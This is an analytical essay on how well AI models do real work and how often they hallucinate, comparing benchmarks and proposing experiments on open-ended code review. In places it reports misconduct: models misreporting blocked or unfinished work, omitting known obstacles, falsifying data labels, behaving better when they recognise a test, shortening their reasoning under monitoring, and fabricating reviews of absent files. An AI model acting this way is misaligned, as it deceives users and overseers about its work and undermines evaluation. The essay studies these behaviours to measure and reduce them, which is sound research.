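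The result on philosophical arguments is also compatible with considerable skill, because a model can be good at rating arguments and still be worse than careful human raters. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on LMCA, the collection of rated arguments in Cooper and colleagues' index. Claude Opus 5 scored well on that index as a whole.

Epoch AI tested usefulness more directly by giving models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), six models attempted tasks in five categories of work that Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The rubric contained the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues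 write that they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

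Poor judgement can lead a model to make a false claim. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, so someone who checked only the figures would have missed the error. The claim about the cause was unfounded, and the experiment's settings contradicted it.

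In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees, even though these two top Epoch's general index of capabilities.

These tests can hide progress, because Epoch removes tasks that models already do well. Before the October test, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The average score on the remaining tasks could stay the same while models take over more of the work.

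The Remote Labor Index, which covers a wider range of work, shows a rapid rise from a low level. Agents attempt real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 does so on 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. These three models also had better supporting software than the earlier agents, which may explain part of the rise.

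Companies' own data suggest a similar gap between benchmarks and everyday work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam estimates the length of task that models would complete 80% of the time if their benchmark scores carried over to real work. His estimates are 33 times the length OpenAI observed internally and 41 times the length Google observed.

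Naam's ratios are so large partly because they depend on converting one benchmark's scores into another's units. Tasks from employees are also harder to check than benchmark tasks, and they can be vaguer or depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down. The gap is good evidence that test scores overstate usefulness, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to weak checking.

### Progress that pass-or-fail verdicts miss

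Most of these results count work as a success only if a demanding person would accept it, so a model could improve for years without its score changing. A researcher's comparison of 12 OpenAI models, published in August 2026, illustrates this with a single task.

The task was to reproduce an experiment that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published in 2018. In it, a small neural network, the judge, has to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two programs take turns choosing the pixels, and both use a search algorithm to plan their choices. One program chooses pixels to lead the judge to the right digit, and the other to lead it to a wrong one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each model met in each of three attempts.

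GPT-3's code was close to nonsense. GPT-3.5 could define an ordinary digit classifier, but even GPT-4 got both the judge and the debate wrong. GPT-4 Turbo often left empty placeholder functions in place of the hard parts. The first real search and debate appeared in one of o1's three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar help its opponent. From GPT-5 onwards, most attempts reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

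The ability appeared almost all at once with GPT-5 when measured as pass or fail, but the number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The two measures look so different because a model passes only if it meets all 14 requirements. If it meets each one with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is p^14.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
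|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | Under 0.01% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 98% | 13.7 | 75% |

Going from meeting 50% of a task's requirements to meeting 80% is a big improvement, but a user would hardly notice it, because nearly every attempt would still fail. Going from 90% to 98% adds only about one more met requirement per attempt, yet it more than triples the success rate. Something similar could be happening with evaluation design, which would fit METR's account of models moving from clearly below the bar to borderline.

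The researcher also argues that in 2023 the task would have seemed impossible to train on with automatic rewards, because every attempt was so bad that a checker couldn't have distinguished between them. Once models began producing partly correct code, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. A task may therefore look impossible to check partly because current models are bad at it.

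This argument works best for tasks that resemble the example. The experiment had a known design, so someone could list what a correct version must contain. Nobody can write an equally good list for a research proposal whose value is still unknown. On TASTE, for example, experienced researchers often disagreed about which proposal was better. Partial scores can also overstate how close a model is to success. Hong and colleagues warn that their 65% may come from the easier criteria, in which case the remaining 35% could take much longer than the first 65%.

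Partial success isn't always useful. A reproduction that meets 13 of 14 requirements saves a researcher a lot of time if the missing piece is an obvious placeholder. But if the unmet requirement is due to a wrong minus sign, the program still runs and gives believable results, and finding the error may take longer than rewriting the code.

### When an unreliable assessment still helps

The same reasoning applies to assessments. A partly wrong review is worth reading if the time its true findings save is more than the time its reader spends checking all of them. Suppose a code review lists ten faults, of which six are real and four are unfounded. Finding each real fault without the review would have taken 30 minutes, and checking any finding takes 10. The review saves

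6 × 30 − 10 × 10 = 80 minutes

even though 40% of its findings are false. More generally, if a true finding is worth v minutes and checking one takes c minutes, the review saves time when the share of true findings is greater than c/v. Here that is one third. The calculation resembles the one Trębacz and colleagues used to decide which comments their reviewer should make, but it treats the review as a whole and takes the reader's side.

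The result depends heavily on how long each finding takes to check. In this table, the ten findings are the same as before and only the checking time varies.

| Minutes to check each finding | Share that must be true to break even | Time saved by the review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 160 minutes |
| 10 | 33% | 80 minutes |
| 18 | 60% | 0 |
| 30 | 100% | −120 minutes |

A programmer can test a claim that a function crashes on an empty list within two minutes, but could need hours to investigate a claim that the design will slow the team down next year. So a model could make unfounded claims at the same rate on both kinds of question and still be much less useful on the open-ended kind. Users who find models less helpful on work that needs judgement may be noticing how long claims take to check, rather than a higher rate of hallucination.

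Readers can also act on every finding without checking it. If acting on a false finding wastes h minutes, the review saves 6 × 30 − 4 × h minutes, which is more than it saves with checking as long as h is under 25. Skipping the checks would be sensible for suggestions about variable names, but not for a supposed security hole that leads a team to rewrite a working module.

Checking can also fail. If the reader spends the 10 minutes on each finding but catches only two of the four false ones, and acting on each of the other two wastes an hour, the 80 minutes saved become 40 minutes lost. This is why convincing errors matter more than frequent ones. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made evaluators accept more wrong answers, so it could make a model less useful without adding any errors. When a model overclaims by reporting unfinished work as complete, as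 Greenblatt often saw, the user has to search for what is missing as well as check what is there.

METR's repair estimates from 2025 allow a rough version of this calculation for real work. The maintainers needed 78 minutes on average to write a change themselves, and METR estimated that repairing the agent's version would take 42 minutes on average. Delegating would save time only if the developer could read the agent's code and find its faults in less than 36 minutes. Code that had passed the tests needed less repair, so the developer would have 52 minutes. An experienced maintainer might manage either, but the margin isn't large, and agents in 2026 should leave less to repair.

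When a model gives a verdict without reasons, there are no findings to check, so its usefulness has to be calculated differently. Suppose an expert picks the better of two proposals 77% of the time and a model does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The expert is then right about 83% of the time when the two agree and about 69% of the time when they disagree, so it never makes sense to follow the model over the expert. The model's verdict is still useful for deciding which choices a second expert should review, as long as the model doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first expert.

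## Hallucination rates across task types and model generations

Most published hallucination rates come from tests of factual questions, with answers that can be checked against a source. These tests are fairly good evidence of whether newer models make up more than older ones when asked for facts. They are much weaker evidence about open-ended tasks, because they don't test how models assess an artefact.

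### Why o3 made more errors than o1

The best-known increase in hallucination rates came with the reasoning models o3 and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) compared both with the older o1 in an April 2025 system card, a report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model. The comparison used SimpleQA and PersonQA, the latter a set of questions on public facts about people.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
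|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

The last column is simply what remains, and probably consists mostly of questions the model declined to answer.

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, but also more right ones. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and said more research was needed to understand why. The table fits that explanation, since o3 answered about 92 of every 100 questions and o1 about 63. Those 29 extra answers amounted to 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, whereas about three quarters of o1's answers were right. So o3 seems to have attempted many questions that o1 did not answer, and to have got most of them wrong.

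Whether that makes o3 worse than o1 depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty equals the credit for a right answer, o1 scores higher, with 31 points to o3's 26. If the penalty is less than about 0.7 of the credit, o3 scores higher. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less knowledge.

Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result deserved the dozens of headlines it received and noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test. On SimpleQA, which other researchers also use, the hallucination rate rose only 7 percentage points from o1 to o3.

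The increase didn't continue, at least among OpenAI's small models. In the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini because it declined to answer most questions. A change in how often models answer can therefore raise or lower the error rate between generations, even if their knowledge changes little.

### How the denominator changes the ranking

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tries to separate knowledge from the habit of guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. It reports a hallucination rate, defined as

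hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The benchmark also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong | 30 | 14 |
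| Declined | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 14% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 43% | 15% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 70% |
| Net score | 10 | 66 |

Model B has the higher hallucination rate but makes fewer than half as many errors. It could lower its rate by becoming less useful. If it declined 40 of the questions it now gets right, it would still make 14 errors, but its rate would fall from 70% (14 out of 20) to 23% (14 out of 60).

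On PersonQA, this formula would give hallucination rates of about 30% for o1, 75% for o4-mini and 80% for o3. o4-mini would therefore rank as slightly less prone to hallucination than o3, although it got 48% of the questions wrong and o3 only 33%.

The rate still indicates how cautious a model is, but it compares models on different questions. A model that answers more questions correctly is left with the hardest ones, and it may be harder for the model to detect that it can't answer these.

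On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so they answer at most 4% of all questions wrongly. But no model other than Fable 5.2 has a net score above 64, so neither Gemini model can have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly.

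LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. Models of this size know little, so they must be declining almost every question they can't answer, or answering it only in part. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

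Net scores show progress more clearly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero, so their wrong answers were nearly as common as their right ones. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for each wrong one. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Leaked questions probably don't explain the improvement, since models score almost the same on the private questions as on the published ones.

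### How newer models report their own work

Models can also mislead by overclaiming, and the latest evidence on this is less encouraging than the evidence on factual recall. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compared two new models with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". A count of unfounded claims would not include such an omission unless the model's report also said or clearly implied that the job was finished.

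The card's highlights, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describe the omitted obstacles as known. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Both details suggest that the models often had the information and left it out, as with the error messages in Greenblatt's example. This is easier to explain on the weak-checking view than on the ordinary-error view, because telling a model to report obstacles doesn't make it better at finding them.

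The fall in improper actions may deserve less trust than the rise in omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the fall could be partly an effect of the testing. The same bias would tend to hide omissions, so it can't easily explain why they rose. Mowshowitz argues that roughly equal scores on most of the alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. His argument relies on a forecast about testing in general, which the scores don't establish.

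This also compares models that one company released about two months apart. Figures from different developers are hard to combine into a longer trend because they often measure different things. For example, Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures for impossible coding tasks. The Claude Opus 4.7 figure counts attempts to cheat, while the GPT-5.5 figure counts false reports of success.

Even one developer's hallucination figures can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI's 2025 card for o3 used fixed sets of questions, while the hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases that users had flagged. Users can flag only the errors they notice. Such cases can also make a newer model look better than it is if the flags came from an older model's answers. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and each gets a random 10% of questions wrong. The older model was wrong on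 every question where users caught its errors, but the newer one will be wrong on only 10% of those questions.

### Long answers with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for long answers. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored each model on only 500 conversations.

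The model must cite a source for every factual claim. A judge model takes five claims from each answer, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support what the model attributed to it. In one example, the model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although they were required to have answers that don't change over time.

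For programming, the judge looks at the whole answer and flags it if it contains an invented package, import or function call. This table gives results for some of the models.

| Model | Law (claims) | Research (claims) | Medicine (claims) | Programming (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 79% | 73% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
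| GPT-5.2, with reasoning and search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |

GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than GPT-5 in all four fields, on the same benchmark and without search. Larger models also did better than smaller ones of the same generation. These results are from early 2026, and today's models are stronger, but the results are direct evidence against a general rise in hallucination from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

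The differences between fields are harder to interpret. Without search, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was more than three times as high for medicine as for programming. With search, its rates in all four fields were between 29% and 33%, so most of the original difference came from the lack of search. Even with search, GPT-5.2's rates differed widely between fields, possibly because it cites more research papers. Many of these are PDFs, which models couldn't open from the links they found.

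The high rates for research and medicine also don't mean that most of the statements were false. On research questions without search, 39% of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, while 84% had content that the source didn't support. A true fact attributed to the wrong guideline fails this second check. So does a claim with a slightly wrong detail, because partial support counts as none.

The programming column isn't comparable with the others because it uses a different unit and a different definition of hallucination. The legal rate would be much higher if it were counted by answer, since a 45% rate per claim would become about 95% for answers with five independent claims. However, the programming check ignores false explanations of what the code does, which lowers its rate.

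Fan and colleagues treat reasoning errors as separate from hallucination, which matters for assessments. By their definition, the claim that the averaging function crashes on an empty list might not count as hallucination, because the reviewer has all the code and reasons about it badly. Jin and Chen found that false claims about a program's logic were the most common reason models gave for rejecting correct code.

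In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. This repetition can account for only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have become harder, since the prompt for the simulated lawyer or law student asks for questions that are "specific and focused". In programming the rate fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to conversations moving from building something to fixing one function.

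The answers in *HalluHard* are open-ended in form, as its website says. A typical medical question asks the model to discuss the role of a class of cancer drugs "according to authoritative guidelines". There are many good ways to write that essay, but the judge scores only claims about what a source says. Statements without a citation, including hedges and opinions, are excluded before scoring. None of the example questions asks whether a guideline is well designed, a task closer to a code review or a design critique.

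### What else differs between tasks

Comparing hallucination rates on short factual questions with rates on long answers usually doesn't isolate the effect of open-endedness, because four other factors change at the same time.

One reason hallucination rates differ is difficulty, especially how obscure the subject is. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family can hallucinate at a rate of around 1% on LongFact, an older benchmark of long answers, even without browsing. On HalluHard, the same family's average rates without search were between 65% and 85%. Both benchmarks require long answers, so length alone can't explain the gap. LongFact's topics are well documented online, while HalluHard is designed to test obscure details and exact citations. Obscurity seems to matter within a single kind of task too. GPT-5 invented something in 29% of its answers about Python, a very popular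 language, but in 63% of those about Scala, a less common one.

Search access can matter just as much. On SimpleQA, o3 answered about half of the questions wrongly. GPT-5 with reasoning and search gets 95% right, and about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are thought to be wrong. The error rate would look far higher on a long-answer test run without search, but most of that increase might disappear if the model could search in both tests.

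Answer length affects the number of errors more reliably than the rate. When Fan and colleagues raised Opus 4.5's reasoning effort on legal questions, the number of distinct sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073, while its hallucination rate stayed at about 45%. At the same rate, more claims mean more errors for the reader to find. GPT-5.2 also cited more sources with more reasoning, but its hallucination rate fell from 46% with no reasoning to 26% at the highest setting.

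Willingness to abstain may be the most important difference for open-ended tasks. Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as the height of a mountain that doesn't exist. Models declined to answer these far more often than they declined in the long answers. They also declined more often when the subject was invented than when it was obscure, perhaps because a model has seen just enough about an obscure painting, for example, to guess. The hallucination rate didn't seem to depend on the field.

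This is some evidence that the form of an answer affects how likely a model is to say it doesn't know. A model that can't answer a short question can do little except guess or decline. In an essay, it can continue past an uncertain point, and the prompt's requirement for citations may make it more likely to supply one. But the short questions weren't shortened versions of the long ones, so differences between the questions could also explain the result.

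## Experiments that could test for a rise

An experiment could avoid most of these differences by asking both kinds of question about the same artefact. Anyone with access to a few models, some recent unpublished code and time to check claims could run this experiment.

### Two questions about one function

In separate conversations, the experimenter shows a model a function, such as the averaging function from the first section, and asks either a checkable question ("What does this function return for an empty list?") or an open-ended one ("Is this function well designed?"). Each time, the model must give an answer and eight supporting statements about the function, each specific enough to test by reading or running the code. A checker marks every statement as founded or unfounded, and the experimenter compares the share of unfounded statements for the two questions without scoring the answers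 themselves.

Fixing the number of statements stops long answers from looking worse just because they contain more claims, and it stops a model from giving a vague answer with few claims to count. But the quota is artificial, and a model may pad its answer with obvious statements when a question doesn't need that many, such as eight to explain what happens to an empty list. The experimenter should therefore also collect a smaller set of answers without the quota.

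Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, have already varied the question while keeping the material fixed. They asked three AI tools five questions, from very broad to very specific, about documents on the proposed US ban on TikTok. Most errors were unsupported interpretations, such as a claim about an article's intended audience, and few involved invented names or numbers. But errors weren't limited to broad questions, since ChatGPT and Gemini made things up in response to the most specific question however many documents they had. The study was small, with 40 answers and one annotator.

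*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compares general research questions, factual recall and questions with false premises on the same legal texts. Llama3-8B, a small model, was especially prone to hallucinate on the general questions, while GPT-5 with one of the search methods did well on them. The difference between question types may therefore depend on the model. However, these questions were about what the documents contain, not how good they were.

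Claims can differ in difficulty even when both questions are about the same function, because a model answering the open-ended question chooses what to discuss and may choose something hard, such as how the function handles a million readings. To account for this, the experimenter can turn every statement from both sets of answers into a direct question, such as "does this function crash on an empty list?", and ask the same model each question several times in new conversations.

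Suppose 15 of 100 claims in the design assessments are unfounded. If the model repeats 13 of the 15 mistakes when asked about them directly, it probably can't do better. If it repeats only 4, it could have got most of them right when writing the assessment. The experimenter also has to ask about the true claims, because answers chosen for being wrong will look better on a second attempt by chance. Half the questions should suggest the opposite answer ("does this function handle an empty list correctly?"), since asking whether a function crashes hints that it might.

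The wording of the main questions needs similar care. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models for code hallucination and found that the hallucination rate differed by 21 percentage points (95% interval: 8 to 34) between prompts framed as documentation and prompts framed as questions. If each kind of question had only one wording, the wording could produce a gap of that size even if open-endedness had no effect, so the experimenter should write perhaps ten wordings for each kind.

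An experimenter can test whether newer models do better by giving successive models the same functions and prompts. It's best to save all the answers and grade them together with one version of one judge model. If each generation's answers went to the best judge available at the time, a newer model could seem less reliable only because its judge was stricter.

### How many answers are enough

To detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the experimenter needs about

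n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

claims for each kind of question. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If 10% of claims are unfounded for the checkable question and 15% for the open-ended one, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 claims each.

A rate of 10% is a reasonable guess for older models. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a benchmark of 15 questions about code, models hallucinated in 58.3% of their answers on average. If each answer had made eight independent claims, about 10% of claims would have been hallucinated. Today's models may do much better, in which case the experiment would need more claims. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,800 claims for each question.

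The formula also assumes that claims are independent, and claims in the same answer usually aren't. A model that misunderstands what a function is for may get several details wrong as a result. In the TikTok experiment, an answer that contained any hallucination contained between 1.5 and 4 on average, depending on the tool. The usual correction multiplies the number of claims by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

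where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. With eight claims and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.4. The experiment then needs about 1,640 claims for each question, or 205 answers. This table shows how the requirement changes under other assumptions.

| Claims per answer | Correlation within an answer | Claims for each question | Answers for each question |
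|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 680 | 85 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1,640 | 205 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 3,070 | 385 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1,090 | 275 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 2,730 | 170 |

Asking for 16 claims per answer instead of 8 reduces the number of answers needed by only about 35 and adds over a thousand claims to check. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, so a pilot with 30 or 40 answers is worthwhile. The plan is slightly cautious because both questions concern the same functions, so comparing the two answers for each function should remove some of the noise.

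Testing whether the gap changes between generations takes more answers. In the invented example from the first section, the older model made unfounded claims at rates of 4% and 12%, and its successor at 1% and 6%. Detecting that the gap shrank from 8 percentage points to 5 would take about 550 answers for each combination of model and question, or 2,200 in all.

Most of the work is checking claims. At two minutes a claim, one person would need about 109 hours to check the 3,280 claims in the basic experiment. A judge model could do most of the checking, with people checking a sample to correct for its errors, but those errors would also shrink the measured difference between rates. If the judge catches 85% of unfounded claims and passes 90% of sound ones, true rates of 10% and 15% appear as 17.5% and about 21%. Detecting that smaller difference would take about 1,740 independent claims for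 each question instead of 680.

### Code with nothing wrong

In the basic experiment, some of the functions will have real faults, so a model that tends to criticize will sometimes be right by luck. Using only correct functions isolates the tendency to invent faults. The experimenter can ask "what is wrong with this function?" and count the claims that the function fails, crashes or breaks its specification, ignoring complaints about style. Each function should also appear in a second version with a planted bug, so that a model can't do well by approving everything.

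This variation depends on the functions being sound. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models and found serious problems with the original benchmarks. Counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit of their labels. The released code for one benchmark, MBPP, defined its tests but never ran them, which casts doubt on the improvement on MBPP that Jin and Chen attributed to running the code.

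When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs by the original scoring, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results. Correcting the labels lowered the newer models' rate to 5.9%, because the original scoring had counted some true criticisms as mistakes. The corrected rate was 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict. Current models may therefore invent faults in short programs much less often than the older figures suggest, and asking for a fuller review seems to raise the rate only a little.

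Farrag also chose the analysis before the main run and set 5 percentage points as the smallest increase that would matter in practice. Anyone testing for a rise should do something similar, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. To rule out a gap of 5 points or more, they need an equivalence test. If the true rate is 10% for both questions, about 185 answers to each would give an 80% chance of ruling it out.

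Farrag also found that the 533 pairs of programs in MBPP covered only 91 distinct requirements, so one wrong label could count against the same model several times. The 205 answers to each question should therefore concern 205 different functions, with near-copies counted as one function.

### An attachment that isn't there

An experimenter can avoid doubtful labels by asking the model to review an attached function without attaching one. Every claim about the function is then fabricated, and a checker needs no programming skill to recognize this. They can ask both the checkable and the open-ended question this way and compare how often the model answers each instead of pointing out that the file is missing.

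OpenAI has run a test like this on several models, using questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) separates prompts that demanded a strict output format, such as a single integer, from more lenient ones.

| Model | Share of deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| o3 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 9% |
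| GPT-5.1 | 34% strict, 34% lenient |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% strict, 54% lenient |

Establishing a trend requires more than two models and more than one test. Comparing only o3 with GPT-5 would suggest that the problem was nearly solved, but GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5. GPT-5's low rate may reflect practice at this kind of test, because OpenAI had trained it on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. While the rate on this test rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of deceptive answers in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6% by OpenAI's measurements.

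Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tried the same thing with visual questions in 20 subjects. Leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were given no image but confidently described one more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to prompts, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

What models invent is also informative. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered it, and many were of conditions that would have required urgent treatment. A model asked to review a missing function might similarly lean towards finding faults, which would show that it is inclined to criticize code before it has seen any.

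This suggests a direct test of indifference. The experimenter collects a hundred reviews written with the function attached and a hundred written without it, discards any that mention the missing file, and checks whether a reader can tell the two groups apart. If the reader does no better than chance, the function had little influence on the reviews. Asadi and colleagues propose a similar comparison for images.

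A harder version removes only part of the artefact. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine current models on 452 images from which an essential part had been edited out, asking whether that part was visible. The models answered correctly for 94% to nearly 100% of the original images but only 40% to 70% of the edited ones. With code, the experimenter could delete a helper function that the rest of the file calls, then check whether the model's review describes what the missing function does. This is closer to everyday use, since people often paste in only part of a project.

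All nine models failed on 73 of the edited images, and all nine succeeded on 72. Repeating the test changed no model's overall rate by more than 4 points. So the choice of artefacts matters a lot, and an experimenter with a limited budget should add artefacts before adding repeat runs.

### Permission to abstain and warnings about checks

Requiring eight statements could itself cause the model to invent some, as requiring a single integer seems to have done with GPT-5.2. To measure this, the experimenter adds a sentence to half the prompts saying that the model may give fewer statements, or none, if the code doesn't settle the matter.

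The share of claims that are unfounded isn't enough to show whether the option helped. Suppose a model makes 12 unfounded claims and 88 sound ones without the option. If it drops 7 of the unfounded claims and 40 of the sound ones with the option, the unfounded share falls only from 12% to 9%, and the reader loses nearly half of the sound claims. If it drops the same 7 but only 5 sound ones, the share falls to 6% and the reader loses few sound claims. In the second case, the model can identify doubtful claims well enough to be useful.

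Another change to the prompt could test the weak-checking view. In one version, the model is told that an engineer will test every statement by running the code. In a second, it is told that nobody will check the statements before the user acts on them. A third version doesn't mention checking, and a fourth only asks the model to be careful. The fourth is needed because any reminder might make a model work harder. The warning about checks is evidence that the prospect of checking matters only if it reduces unfounded claims by more than the request for care does.

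The GPT-6 Astra card reports results from a simulated research task that Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, ran for OpenAI. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. This suggests that a few sentences of context can affect honesty, although the behaviour was already rare and explaining the harm isn't the same as announcing a check.

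OpenAI also found that telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make the model shorten that reasoning disproportionately. Telling a model that it is being monitored might therefore change how much it writes without making it more accurate. To detect answers that have only become blander, a rater who doesn't know which prompt produced each answer should judge how informative its statements are.

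### Predictions that come due

None of these variations tests the verdict, but the experimenter can ask the model for the predictions that a verdict such as "hard to maintain" implies. For example, the model could estimate the probability that someone will report a bug in a module within six months, or that a new developer will need more than an hour to add a feature to it. For comparison, it could also predict something a computer can measure the same day, such as whether the function will process a million readings in under a second.

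A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A model that always says 50% scores 0.25. It should also have to beat a forecaster who knows only how often modules in that project get bug reports, since a model could do fairly well by learning that one number.

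The developers mustn't see the forecasts, because someone who reads that a module is likely to fail may rewrite it. All the models should make their forecasts on the same day, since the training data of a model released three months later may include some of the outcomes. Using old projects would avoid the wait, but the models' training data may then include the projects' later history.

When no outcome would show whether a model's answer is correct, as with the value of some research programmes, the experimenter can only compare the answer with expert opinion.

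### What the three views predict

This table sets out what each view would lead someone to expect.

| Test | Weak-checking view | Ordinary-error view | Indifference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions about the same artefact | More unfounded claims in assessments, most of which the model avoids when asked directly | Similar rates for equally difficult claims, with the same mistakes when asked directly | Plausible claims, and a verdict that hardly changes when the artefact does |
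| Successive models | The rate falls faster for the checkable question | The rate falls for both | Claims may improve while verdicts still ignore the artefact |
| Sound code | Invented faults, because criticism looks thorough | False praise about as common as false criticism | The same complaints about sound and faulty code |
| Missing attachment | More fabrication when the user wants an assessment | Little fabrication by capable models for either question | Reviews that resemble those written with the code attached |
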